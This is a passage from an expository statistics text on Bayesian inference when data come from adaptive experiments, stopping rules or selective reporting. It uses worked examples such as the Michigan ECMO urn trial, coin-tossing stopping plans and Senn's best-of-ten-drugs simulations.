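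4. Among the kept runs, count how often the hypothesis is true.

This method counts evenings as in the 1,000-evening example, but a computer simulates them. The analyst should report the result's random error. If the analyst keeps K runs and the hypothesis is true in a fraction p of them, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). For the win-chaser, the player returns to A in about 50,000 of 100,000 runs, so with p = 0.8 the standard error is 0.0018. A result of 0.81 would be more than five standard errors too high, so an analyst who gets it should look for a bug.

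K counts only the kept runs, so the estimate is imprecise when the event is rare. If an event happens once in 10,000 runs, then 100,000 runs leave about ten, and an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13. Two better methods follow from the weighted-average formula.

The analyst can record the full-history posterior for each kept run instead of whether the hypothesis was true. In the win-chaser example, each run contributes 16/17 or 1/2 instead of 1 or 0. These numbers vary less, so the standard error falls by about half. Recording 1 or 0 would take nearly four times as many runs to reach the same precision.

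If the event specifies every choice but none of the payouts, the analyst can also keep every run. The simulated player makes the choices in the event, the computer draws only the payouts, and the analyst weights each run by c(H), the probability that the rule would have made those choices after those payouts. The error now depends on how uneven the weights are. A common way to approximate it is to replace K with the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

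*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) is a good example of how to report simulation results. It simulates adaptive trials 10,000 times per setting and gives the largest standard error for each kind of result, such as 0.46 percentage points for the coverage of its confidence intervals.

### An urn and a heart-lung machine

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan were using *extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, or ECMO, to treat newborns whose lungs were failing. ECMO uses a modified heart-lung machine to take blood out of the body, add oxygen and return it. The doctors expected most of the sickest babies to die without it. They felt they had to run a randomised trial but didn't want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the patients. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*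 (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a design called *randomised play-the-winner*.

The statisticians assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, they drew a ball, gave the baby that treatment and put the ball back. They then added a ball for the same treatment if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, they stopped drawing and gave that treatment to every later baby.

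The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next eight babies drew ECMO and survived. The urn had now gained ten ECMO balls, so the last two babies received ECMO without a draw, and they survived too. In total, eleven babies had ECMO and one had conventional treatment.

A technician who services the ECMO machine might know which treatment each baby received, in order, but not who lived. One extreme hypothesis is that ECMO always saves the baby and conventional treatment never does, and another is that both always do. Each hypothesis makes every outcome certain, so under each only one history fits what the technician knows. The probability of that history is the product of the probabilities of the draws that assigned the treatments.

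- If ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 1/22.
- If both always work, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 × … × 10/12 = 1/132.

The second product has one more factor because the eleventh baby's treatment would also have been drawn from the urn. If the second baby had survived, the urn would have gained a conventional ball instead of an ECMO ball, and it would have reached ten added ECMO balls one baby later.

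The allocation alone therefore favours "ECMO always works, conventional treatment never does" by 6 to 1. Starting from even odds, the technician should give it a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each of the twelve babies, the probability of this order would have been 1/4096 under either hypothesis, and the technician would have learned nothing. (Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes the Michigan design as having a fixed total of ten patients. On that reading, the ratio for those ten is 5 to 1. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* puts the probability of the allocation under the urn at 2.8%, which is lower than the 1/22, or 4.5%, that follows from the rule as Bartlett and colleagues describe it.)

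The factor of 6 comes entirely from the second baby, the one on conventional treatment. Under both hypotheses, every baby on ECMO survives. They differ only on whether the second baby died, and the unbroken run of ECMO that followed is six times as probable if that baby did. The technician didn't see what happened to the second baby and is using the later allocations as evidence about it.

Less extreme hypotheses give a weaker result. Keep the assumption that ECMO always works, and suppose that the survival rate on conventional treatment is either 0.1, which is what the investigators expected, or 0.9. The second baby could now have lived or died under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is

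(0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.5 / 1.5, or about 3.7 to 1.

The technician's probability that the rate is 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Someone who also knew that the baby had died would put it at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, whether the doctors had used the urn or a coin.

Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls, which would probably have put more than one baby in the control group. Each new ball changes the allocation probabilities less when the urn is fuller, so the allocation would also have revealed less. With the same extreme hypotheses, order of treatments and stopping rule, the ratio would have been 4.7 to 1 with two pairs and 4 to 1 with three.

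### What the full ECMO results support

If an analyst knows all twelve outcomes, the urn's assignment probabilities cancel out of the update, so the analyst doesn't need to know them. The prior still matters a good deal with only twelve babies. With uniform priors on both survival rates, *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* gives a probability of 0.99 that ECMO is better. If the analyst gives half the prior probability to the two treatments being exactly equal, the figure is 0.86. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives a range of 88% to 99% across various priors.

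P-values depend heavily on the urn. Begg (1990) collected several for the same data in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*. An analysis that assumes ordinary randomisation instead of the urn can give 0.001, or 0.083 if it holds the group sizes and the number of deaths fixed. L. J. Wei took the urn into account and got 0.051. With the urn still taken into account, the p-value is 0.28 if the group sizes and the number of deaths are held fixed, and 0.62 if the group sizes and the exact sequence of outcomes are held fixed.

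Part of the disagreement is over whether to hold the group sizes fixed. In an ordinary randomised trial they are *ancillary*, meaning that their probabilities don't depend on how well the treatments work, so an analyst can fix them without losing evidence. Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, points out that they aren't ancillary when the allocation depends on results, and the technician's calculation relies on the same fact. Lane also found that fixing the group sizes in these adaptive trials sometimes gives more precise estimates, although several statisticians had concluded that analysts shouldn't do it.

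The cancellation also doesn't make up for having only one control patient. Ware reports that critics noticed this baby was the most severely ill in the study. An analysis that treats all twelve babies as alike will attribute to ECMO some of the difference in survival caused by how sick they were. Ware and colleagues in Boston judged that the Michigan results said very little about conventional treatment, so they ran another trial. They randomised evenly until four babies in one group had died. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died and none of the nine on ECMO. The Michigan doctors had expected 20% or less to survive on conventional treatment, but 60% did.

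Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, and it is now a standard treatment. But according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), people still treat the Michigan trial as a key example against response-adaptive randomisation, because of the extreme imbalance between the groups and the arguments over how to interpret the trial.

### Estimating payoffs from choices alone

A long run of choices from a learning algorithm can reveal much more than the technician's short one. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies the *inverse bandit* problem, in which an observer sees every choice an algorithm makes but none of its rewards, and tries to estimate the average reward of each option. For a natural class of algorithms, a single run is enough. A good algorithm doesn't reject an inferior option immediately. It needs more tries to reject one that is nearly as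 good as the best than one that is much worse, so the number of tries gives information about the size of the gap in average reward.

But the observer can't learn everything this way. If every option paid one unit more, an algorithm that responds only to differences would make the same choices. To estimate the average rewards, and not just the gaps between them, the observer must know the best option's average reward, though not which option it is. The algorithm must also react to rewards, so the observer would learn nothing about the machines from even a million rounds of the loyal player's choices.

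### The average of a dropped option

People often hear about an event together with an average, such as "we dropped design C, which had a 2% click rate". A frequentist naturally asks whether such averages tend to be too high or too low over many repetitions in which the event occurs. The average error over those repetitions is the *conditional bias*. Unlike a posterior, it is calculated with the true success rates held fixed across repetitions, as if the analyst had skipped step 1 of the simulation.

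Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a general result about the direction of the bias. They treat each option as having a stack of results prepared in advance, with each play uncovering the next one. For a given option and event, the score is 1/N if the event happens, where N is the number of times the option was played, and 0 if it doesn't. If raising any one of the option's results, with everything else fixed, can never increase the score, then the option's observed average is too low or correct, on average, over the repetitions in which the event occurs. If raising a result can never decrease the score, the observed average is too high or correct, on average, over those repetitions.

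A win-chaser who starts on A and has two rounds leaves A if the first play fails and stays if it succeeds. A's average observed success rate is therefore too low when the player leaves after one play. An inspector leaves after a success instead, so the average is too high. The table gives A's average observed success rate for each event when A is a good machine with a true rate of 0.8.

| Player | When the player leaves A after one play | When the player returns to A |
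|---|---|---|
| Win-chaser | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inspector | 1 | 0.4 |

Most algorithms behave more like the win-chaser. Shin and colleagues apply their theorem to two methods for finding the best of several options. Lil'UCB keeps playing the option with the highest optimistic estimate until one option has received a large enough share of the plays. Sequential halving plays all remaining options equally in each round, then drops the worse half. With either method, an option's average is too high or correct if the algorithm picks it as the best, and too low or correct if it doesn't.

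The errors can be large. Shin and colleagues ran lil'UCB 100,000 times on three options with true averages of 1, 0.5 and 0, using settings that make the bias easy to see. When the algorithm correctly picked the best option, that option's observed average was 0.2 too high. When it picked the middle option, the best option's observed average was 0.93 too low, and when it picked the worst, 1.15 too low. These low averages would make the algorithm's mistakes hard to notice.

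A Bayesian who knows the counts doesn't need a separate correction for this, because the prior already pulls extreme averages toward the middle. When the win-chaser leaves A after one failure, A's observed success rate is 0, but A still has a 0.2 chance of being good, so its true rate averages 0.32 over such evenings. Someone who hears only that the player dropped A after one play should estimate A's success rate as 0.32 if the player is a win-chaser and 0.68 if an inspector.

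## Learning that an experiment stopped early

Someone who learns only that an experiment stopped early needs to know the stopping rule to interpret that fact, but someone who sees every result doesn't. Many statisticians accept the first claim but resist the second because it seems to let experimenters collect data until the results look impressive, then report them as if the results hadn't affected when the experiment stopped.

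### "It ended after two tosses"

A coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads with probability 0.75. An experimenter tosses the coin in another room, and an observer hears only that the experiment ended after two tosses. The probability that the coin is biased, given this news, depends on the experimenter's plan. In the last three plans below, the experimenter makes four tosses unless the first two trigger an early stop.

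| Plan | P(ends after two), biased | P(ends after two), fair | Posterior for the biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tosses, whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Stop on two heads | 9/16 | 4/16 | 9/13, or 0.69 |
| Stop on two tails | 1/16 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| Stop if the two tosses match | 10/16 | 8/16 | 5/9, or 0.56 |

The fact that an experiment continued is also evidence. Under the stop-on-two-heads plan, the experimenter makes all four tosses with probability 7/16 if the coin is biased and 12/16 if it is fair. An observer who hears that the tossing continued should therefore lower the probability of the biased coin from 1/2 to 7/19, or about 0.37.

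The news that a clinical trial stopped early can be evidence about whether the drug works. *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (Caruso, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary trial that checks its results after every 12 patients, up to 36. Patients' responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the investigators stop at the first check if the average response is above 0.85 (the drug works) or below −0.85 (it doesn't). The chance of crossing the upper threshold is about 0.0016 if the drug has no effect and about 0.11 if the true average effect is 0.5. Hearing that the trial stopped at the first check because the drug worked therefore favours an effect of 0.5 over no effect by about 70 to 1. Hearing only that it stopped at the first check lowers the ratio to about 35 to 1, because a drug with no effect is equally likely to cross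 either threshold.

### Three heads in four tosses

Now the observer learns the results as well, and they are three heads and one tail. Any particular ordering of these has probability 27/256 with the biased coin and 16/256 with the fair one. If the experimenter planned four tosses, four orderings are possible. If the plan was to stop on two heads, only two are, because the experimenter would have quit before completing head-head-head-tail or head-head-tail-head. The total probabilities are

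- 4 × 27/256 against 4 × 16/256 with four planned tosses, and
- 2 × 27/256 against 2 × 16/256 with the stop-on-two-heads plan.

The ratio is 27 to 16 both times, so the posterior is 27/43, or about 0.63. The number of possible orderings cancels, as it did for the coin with nine heads and three tails.

We can check this by counting. Suppose the experimenter applies the stop-on-two-heads plan to 512 coins, half of them biased. The tossing stops early for 208 coins, of which 144 (9/13) are biased, and continues for 304, of which 112 (7/19) are biased. Of those 304, 86 give three heads and a tail, and 54 of the 86 (27/43) are biased.

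### Dividing by the probability of continuing

In 2023 Flournoy and Tarima objected that the usual update makes no use of the decision to stop or continue. They proposed a posterior that conditions on that decision, and Caruso and colleagues extended it to trials with several interim checks. Their formula divides the probability of the data by the probability of the investigators' decisions and keeps the original prior.

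For three heads in four tosses under the stop-on-two-heads plan, the formula divides 54/256 by 7/16 to get 27/56 for the biased coin, and 32/256 by 12/16 to get 1/6 for the fair coin. The likelihood ratio is now 81 to 28, and the posterior is 81/109, or about 0.74. If this posterior were correct, about 64 of the 86 coins in the count would be biased, but only 54 are.

The error comes from combining the divided likelihood with the original prior. Caruso and colleagues themselves set out the relationship that shows why:

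P(data | θ) = P(decision | θ) × P(data | decision, θ).

The decision to continue is evidence for the fair coin, by 12 to 7. Dividing by the probability of continuing removes that evidence from the likelihood, and the original prior doesn't contain it either, so the proposal leaves out the decision it was meant to take into account. Updating the prior on "it continued" first fixes this. That update gives odds of 7 to 12 for the biased coin, and multiplying by 81/28 gives 27/16, so the posterior is 27/43 again.

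It is also possible to make the opposite mistake. An observer who moves to 7/19 on hearing that the tossing continued, and then multiplies by the undivided ratio of 27/16, gets 63/127, or just under 0.5. This counts the decision twice. Its information must enter exactly once, either inside the ordinary likelihood or through the updated prior. (The answer of 81/109 would be right if the experimenter hid every early ending and started again with the same coin until an experiment ran to four tosses, but that is a form of selection.)

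The ordinary and conditional posteriors can differ greatly. In the imaginary trial, suppose the first 12 patients have an average response of 1.00, so the investigators stop. Caruso and colleagues use a wide prior for the true effect, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.67, so that it has little influence. The ordinary posterior average is then 0.97. Their conditional posterior average is 0.86 lower, at about 0.11, and they take the gap as a sign that the ordinary posterior is too optimistic. But if someone drew true effects from that prior and ran a trial on each, the trials with a first average of 1.00 would have true effects averaging 0.97. All of those trials would have stopped, so knowing that one of them stopped doesn't help estimate its true effect.

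It is still reasonable to suspect that 0.97 is too high, because the prior is so wide. It gives a probability of about 55% that the true effect is larger than 1 in either direction, which is implausibly high for a new drug. With a prior standard deviation of 0.25, the same 12 patients give a posterior average of 0.43.

### Sampling until the result looks significant

The argument over deliberate stopping goes back at least to July 1959, when Leonard Savage lectured to statisticians in London on subjective probability. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the discussion that followed. Savage imagined an experimenter who finds 6 red-eyed flies in a sample of 100 and admits to stopping there because 6 seemed enough to overthrow a theory that about 1% of flies have red eyes. Savage thought the admission didn't affect the evidence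 the flies provide about the theory, just as the plan made no difference to the posterior for nine heads and three tails.

With significance tests, by contrast, researchers who test a true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data will get at least one significant result about 14% of the time. If they continue forever, they are certain to get one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the running average of pure noise, measured in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. Savage blamed the significance level itself, arguing that if a determined experimenter can reach any level they choose, it is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

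In the discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a drawback. If someone deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He also asked whether an experimenter could mislead a Bayesian in the same way, by sampling until the null value was far out in the tail of the posterior.

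Savage answered that nobody can be sure of sampling until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion, any more than they can build a perpetual-motion machine. His example was an urn with either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. The experimenter wants to convince an observer that the urn is mostly red, and draws balls with replacement until the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting one red ahead is 1/3, so the chance of ever getting three ahead is (1/3)³ = 1/27. The experimenter would then fail with probability 26/27, even with unlimited draws.

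The general limit has a short proof. A history that ends when the likelihood ratio for a hypothesis over its rival first reaches k is at least k times as probable under the hypothesis as under the rival. The probabilities of all such histories add up to at most 1 under the hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/k under the rival. If the rival is true, an experimenter who wants a ratio of 10 for the hypothesis therefore has at most a one in ten chance of getting it.

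The win-chaser's posteriors matched the long-run shares of good machines, and Bayesians who check their data as often as they like rely on the same match when they stop. Suppose an experimenter has 54 urns, 27 mostly red and 27 mostly black, and tries to get three reds ahead with each. The experimenter will eventually succeed with every mostly red urn and, on average, with one mostly black urn. On average, then, 27 of the 28 successes come from mostly red urns. The posterior at that point is also 27/28, so the observer is not misled, even though the experimenter was aiming for this result. Earlier checks need no correction, because the last posterior already includes the data behind them. A Bayesian can still cheat by ignoring a later, less favourable check or by changing the prior after seeing the data.

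### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

In 1996 Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that Bayesians whose probabilities are *countably additive* cannot design an experiment that is certain to change their own opinion in a chosen direction. Countable additivity means that for any infinite list of possibilities, at most one of which can happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

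A person's prior has to equal the average of the posteriors they expect to reach. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 can't be certain of ending up at 0.9 or more, because the average would then be at least 0.9. The probability they give to their posterior ever reaching 0.9 can be at most 0.5/0.9, or 5/9.

Countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists as well as finite ones, matters because an experiment with no upper limit on its length has infinitely many possible endings. Some Bayesians require additivity only over finite lists, which allows a lottery in which every positive whole number has the same chance of winning. Each number then has probability 0, although one of them must win. Suppose one machine prints a number from this lottery, and a second tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and prints the number of tosses, so it prints n with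 probability 1/2ⁿ. An observer is about to see a number from one of the machines and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the source. Whatever number appears, it had probability 0 from the first machine and more than 0 from the second. The observer therefore knows before looking that their probability for the second machine will rise from 0.5 to 1.

This matters in practice because analysts often use a "flat" prior, which spreads probability evenly over the whole number line. Such a prior resembles the lottery, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

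### When the hypothesis is a single value

Savage's limit does not fully answer Armitage's question about the null value. Suppose observations have a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean μ, and the observer has a smooth prior for μ, such as a normal distribution centered at 0. An experimenter who samples until the 95% credible interval excludes 0 is certain to succeed, even if μ is exactly 0. Savage replied that an observer with this prior had felt sure from the start that μ was not very close to 0. Someone who thinks μ might be exactly 0 should give that value a positive probability.

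That changes the result a great deal. Suppose the observer gives μ = 0 a probability of one half and spreads the other half over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The experimenter stops as soon as the sample average is 1.96 standard errors from 0, which would be significant at the 5% level in a test that ignores the stopping rule. If we ignore the small overshoot when the experiment stops, the posterior is as follows.

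| Observations when the experimenter stops | Posterior probability that μ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

A barely significant result after 10,000 observations is strong evidence *for* the null hypothesis under this prior. The sample average is only about 0.02, which is much more likely if μ is 0 than if μ could be anywhere within a unit or two of 0.

In the 1959 discussion, George Barnard made a similar point about someone who tests for extrasensory perception until the score reaches a one-in-ten-thousand significance level. Barnard would look at how long that took and treat a very long run as weak evidence. He thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when the alternatives are specified, but relevant when a researcher is checking whether data agree with one hypothesis and hasn't yet thought of any others. Savage, who had learned the stopping-rule principle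 from Barnard in 1952 and had at first thought it scandalous, rejected this distinction. He replied that the alternatives were clear enough here, since the effect of extrasensory perception, if it exists, is presumably small.

David Cox raised a harder problem. After 10,000 observations, the real choice is between μ = 0 and a band about 0.01 wide close to 0. The prior in the table gives such a band only about 0.4% of the probability it assigns to non-zero values, so the choice of prior partly determines the answer in advance. I. J. Good suggested priors that put more probability close to 0. Savage conceded that simple priors often misrepresent what people believe, but saw no reason to replace them with tail probabilities, which are incompatible with every prior. Cox's criticism shows that the 0.94 in the table depends heavily on the prior, though not on the stopping rule.

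### Who is allowed to cheat?

Good liked to say that a user of significance tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls replying that perhaps Bayesians are the ones allowed to cheat, since they are free to ignore the stopping rule. To Mayo's surprise, Good had never thought of it that way. Frequentists require researchers to report the overall error rate, including the effect of trying again and again, and would call it cheating to report the level for a fixed sample size instead.

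Bayesians often reply that evidence shouldn't depend on the experimenter's private intentions, including a stopping plan. Mayo, however, argues that sampling until the result is significant is a different procedure, and a weak test because it could not have ended in a failure to reject the null hypothesis.

The two sides agree about the mathematics but want different guarantees. Mayo wants the frequentist guarantee, which must hold for every fixed value of μ, including exactly 0, while the Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over the prior. With a smooth prior, an experimenter can make the credible interval miss a true value of 0 every time, and the Bayesian's only defence is that the prior gave that value no probability. This defence is good for a physical constant that nobody expects to be exactly 0, but weak in a test for extrasensory perception, where most people believe the value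 is exactly 0 and the observer should have used a prior like the one in the table.

### Does the experiment have to be certain to end?

Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, explains the cancellation differently. If researchers sample until the test rejects the null hypothesis, the experiment ends with probability 1 for every μ. The event "the experiment ended" is therefore ancillary, and conditioning on it does not change the posterior. The stopping rule does change how often the test rejects, so a frequentist has to adjust for it. Giordano contrasts this with researchers who report their data only if the average falls between 19.99 and 20.01. An average in that range is very unlikely if the true mean is 0 and much more likely if it is 20, so the posterior has to take the reporting rule into account.

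Giordano concludes that the stopping-rule principle should apply only to *proper* rules, which are certain to end the experiment eventually. Savage's urn suggests that this restriction is too strong. Drawing until there are three more reds than blacks is not a proper rule, because with a mostly black urn the drawing goes on forever with probability 26/27. Yet 27 of the 28 urns on which the experimenter succeeds are mostly red, which matches the ordinary posterior. Giordano's formula divides each likelihood by the probability of ending, which would reduce the likelihood ratio from 27 to 1 and leave the observer's probability at 0.5. That would be correct if the experimenter could abandon endless runs and start again with the same urn until a run succeeded. Otherwise the division removes the evidence provided by the experiment's ending, and the observer has to restore it through the prior,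 as with the coin.

### What the record must contain

As with the rattling machine, the rule doesn't cancel if the record omits something the experimenter reacted to. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, gives an example in which the record only looks complete. An experimenter tosses a coin four times and reports only the first three results if the fourth is a tail, or all four if it is a head. The observer receives one head and two tails. With the coin from the start of this section, three ordinary tosses with that result give the biased coin a probability of 3/11, or about 0.27. But anyone who knows the rule can tell that a fourth toss came up tails, which lowers the probability to 3/19, or about 0.16. A threshold that the experimenter set using private knowledge causes a similar problem, since the observer can't see the reason for it.

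Even a complete record can mislead an observer who condenses it too far. Lindsey imagines a statistician who plans to stop after a certain number of heads and write down only the number of tails, while the coin keeps repeating the sequence head, tail, tail, tail, tail. The counts are a sufficient summary only if the tosses are independent, and they omit the pattern, which is strong evidence that the tosses aren't. In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly wrote that the stopping rule drops out of Bayesian inference within a model if it depends only on observed data, but that it matters when checking whether the model fits and can make the inference more sensitive to errors in the model.

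## Learning about a result that was selected

A laboratory that tests ten drugs and reports the best result will usually report a number that is too high, because the best result tends to reflect luck as well as a real effect. This is called the *winner's curse*. It is worst when studies have little chance of detecting the effect, as van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved for researchers who report only statistically significant results. Yekutieli (2018), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, cites a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of them, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the remaining studies pooled.

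Frequentists correct for this kind of selection. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian doesn't have to. The posterior is already based on all the data, so it is the same whether the laboratory picked the drug in advance or because it did well. The decision to write about the winner depends only on recorded results, so it cancels, as a player's choice of machine does. Dawid thought the argument was sound, but warned that with a careless prior it could lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

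### The best of ten drugs

Senn's 2008 paper *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* illustrates the claim with simulated drugs. The drugs' true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the laboratory's average for each drug adds noise with variance 4. For a Bayesian who knows these figures, the posterior mean of a drug's true effect is one fifth of its observed average.

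Senn simulated 1,000 screens of ten drugs. In 500 of them he picked one drug at random, and in the other 500 he picked the drug with the highest observed average. He then fitted a line to each group, predicting true effects from observed ones. If Dawid is right, both lines should have a slope of 0.2. The slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners.

The winner's curse still occurs. Over many screens, the best drug's observed average is about 3.4, but its true effect is only about 0.7. The ordinary posterior already corrects for this, because its mean is a fifth of the observed average, or about 0.7.

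It seems strange that the other nine results don't matter. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, explains this by how much knowledge the prior implies. Someone who is sure that true effects follow a particular normal distribution knows as much about drugs in general as someone who has tested thousands of them with enormous samples, so nine more noisy results add nothing. Most people who write down a normal prior don't know this much, and they may not notice that they have claimed to.

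### Drugs that resemble one another

Chemists often test a family of similar compounds, so a good result for one is encouraging for the rest. In Senn's second model, half of the variance in true effects comes from an average that the whole class shares, and half from differences between its drugs. The long-run slope is still 0.20 for a random drug, but it rises to about 0.33 for the best of ten. The line for the best of ten is also lower than the line for a random drug at most of the values a winner is likely to have.

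The fitted lines use only the reported number. An observer who hears that the best drug scored 3 also learns that the other nine scored less than 3, which is a reason to doubt that the class is especially good. The observer would not learn this if the drug had been chosen at random.

For an observer who sees all ten results, selection is irrelevant again. With these variances, the posterior average for any drug is

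(3 × its own result + 8 × the average of the other nine) / 19.

A drug that scored 3 gets an estimate of 0.47 if the others averaged 0, and 0.89 if they averaged 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the drug scored highest, so Dawid's claim still holds as long as the posterior uses all the data. Ignoring the other nine results worked only because the drugs were unrelated.

In a more extreme case from Senn, a laboratory takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the highest average. The table shows the posterior mean of the drug's true effect for someone who knows that the reported average is 3 and how the laboratory chose it.

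| What the ten averages measure | The laboratory picked one at random | The laboratory picked the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated drugs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ten drugs from one class | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| One drug, ten times | 0.6 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, a drug with no effect would produce a highest average of about 3.1, so a score of 3 is unimpressive. Whether selection matters to someone who hears only the winning result depends on how much they would have learned about the winner from the unreported results.

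The analyst has to decide in the prior how alike the drugs are, which wouldn't be necessary if only one drug had been tested. In another of Senn's examples, where the noise has variance 0.5, the best drug scores 3 and the others average 1. With 100 drugs, Senn's formula gives the best one an estimate of 1.01 if all the drugs have the same true effect, 2 if half the prior variance is common to all of them, and 2.2 if a fifth of it is.

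### Tossing until a result qualifies

The coin from the last section, equally likely to be fair or to land heads with probability 0.75, shows more clearly why repeated attempts matter. An experimenter tosses it in batches of four and reports a batch only if it has at least three heads. The probabilities, in 256ths, are:

| | Exactly three heads | Four heads | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 108 | 81 | 189 |
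| Fair coin | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Suppose the experimenter makes a single batch and reports exactly three heads. The probability that the coin is biased is 27/43, or about 0.63. This is the same as for three heads in four planned tosses, because the experimenter would have withheld only a worse batch. If the observer hears only that the batch qualified, the probability is 189/269, or 0.70. If the observer expected to hear about any qualifying batch and hears nothing, it is 67/243, or 0.28.

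Suppose the experimenter keeps tossing the same coin, discarding batches until one qualifies. Either coin will eventually produce a qualifying batch, so learning that one was found leaves the probability at 1/2. A report of exactly three heads now lowers the probability that the coin is biased, because four heads was also possible and the biased coin produces it more often. Among qualifying batches, exactly three heads has probability 108/189 = 4/7 with the biased coin and 64/80 = 4/5 with the fair one. The posterior is 5/12, or about 0.42. To check this, take 280 coins of each kind. The experimenter reports exactly three heads for 160 biased coins and 224 fair ones, and 160/384 is 5/12.

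Most experimenters would give up at some point. The answer then lies between these two cases.

| Most batches the experimenter would try | Posterior after "exactly three heads" | Posterior after "a batch qualified" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.42 | 0.50 |

If the experimenter also mentions that two batches failed before this one, the observer no longer needs to know the limit. The probability that the coin is biased is then 0.20, lower than any value in the table, so an honest count of failed attempts can matter more than the result.

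The experimenter could also use a new coin for every batch and discard the coin along with any batch that doesn't qualify. An observer who wants to know about the coin in the report then again gets 27/43 and 189/269, however many coins the experimenter tried, because each discarded batch was evidence about a different coin.

Yekutieli calls the coin's bias a "random" parameter if the experimenter discards the coin along with its results, and a "fixed" parameter if the coin stays and only the tosses change. For a fixed parameter θ,

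posterior ∝ prior × P(data | θ) / P(selected | θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". For a random parameter, the analyst leaves out the division. Dividing in this way gave the wrong answer for a trial that continued past an interim check, because nobody had rerun that trial until it continued. Here somebody has rerun the batches until one qualified, so the division is correct.

Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, had already drawn this distinction. In their example, a scientist consults a statistician only when a trial produces no more than one success, where a "success" can be a bad reaction to a drug. With a uniform prior and one reaction among 20 patients, the 95% credible interval for the reaction rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.24 if every trial tests a different drug. If the scientist kept testing the same drug until a trial qualified, the interval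 runs from 0.06 to 0.98. In that case the statistician could have seen only zero reactions or one, so one is the worse possible result, and even a very harmful drug would eventually produce it.

Mandel and Rinott also describe a conflict that frequentists can't avoid in this situation. The scientist wants intervals that are right 95% of the time over all her trials, and the standard method provides them. But suppose that every drug she tests harms more than a quarter of patients. The standard interval for one reaction in 20 patients ends just below 0.25, so the statistician is wrong every time the scientist asks for help. A Bayesian whose prior describes the drugs avoids this conflict, because the prior gives no probability to rates of a quarter or less.

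### When a report can be taken at face value

In 1977 Dawid and James Dickey asked when an observer can ignore the fact that data were reported selectively. Their condition is that the informant was equally likely to make the report after every result that fits it. This is close to Rubin's condition that data be missing at random.

Suppose a friend watches one batch of four tosses and truthfully says "at least three heads". If the friend would always have said this after three or four heads, the observer can simply condition on there being at least three heads, and the probability of the biased coin is 189/269, or about 0.70. Suppose instead that the friend would have said "all four" half of the time after seeing four heads. The report "at least three" then makes exactly three heads more likely than before, and the probability of the biased coin falls to about 0.67.

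A report of the exact result is consistent with only one result, so it meets the condition automatically. This is why the experimenter's silence about bad batches made no difference when there was only one batch. With repeated batches, the result is the whole series, and the experimenter has reported only the last batch. The observer mistakenly treats that batch as one chosen beforehand, when it is the one on which the experimenter stopped.

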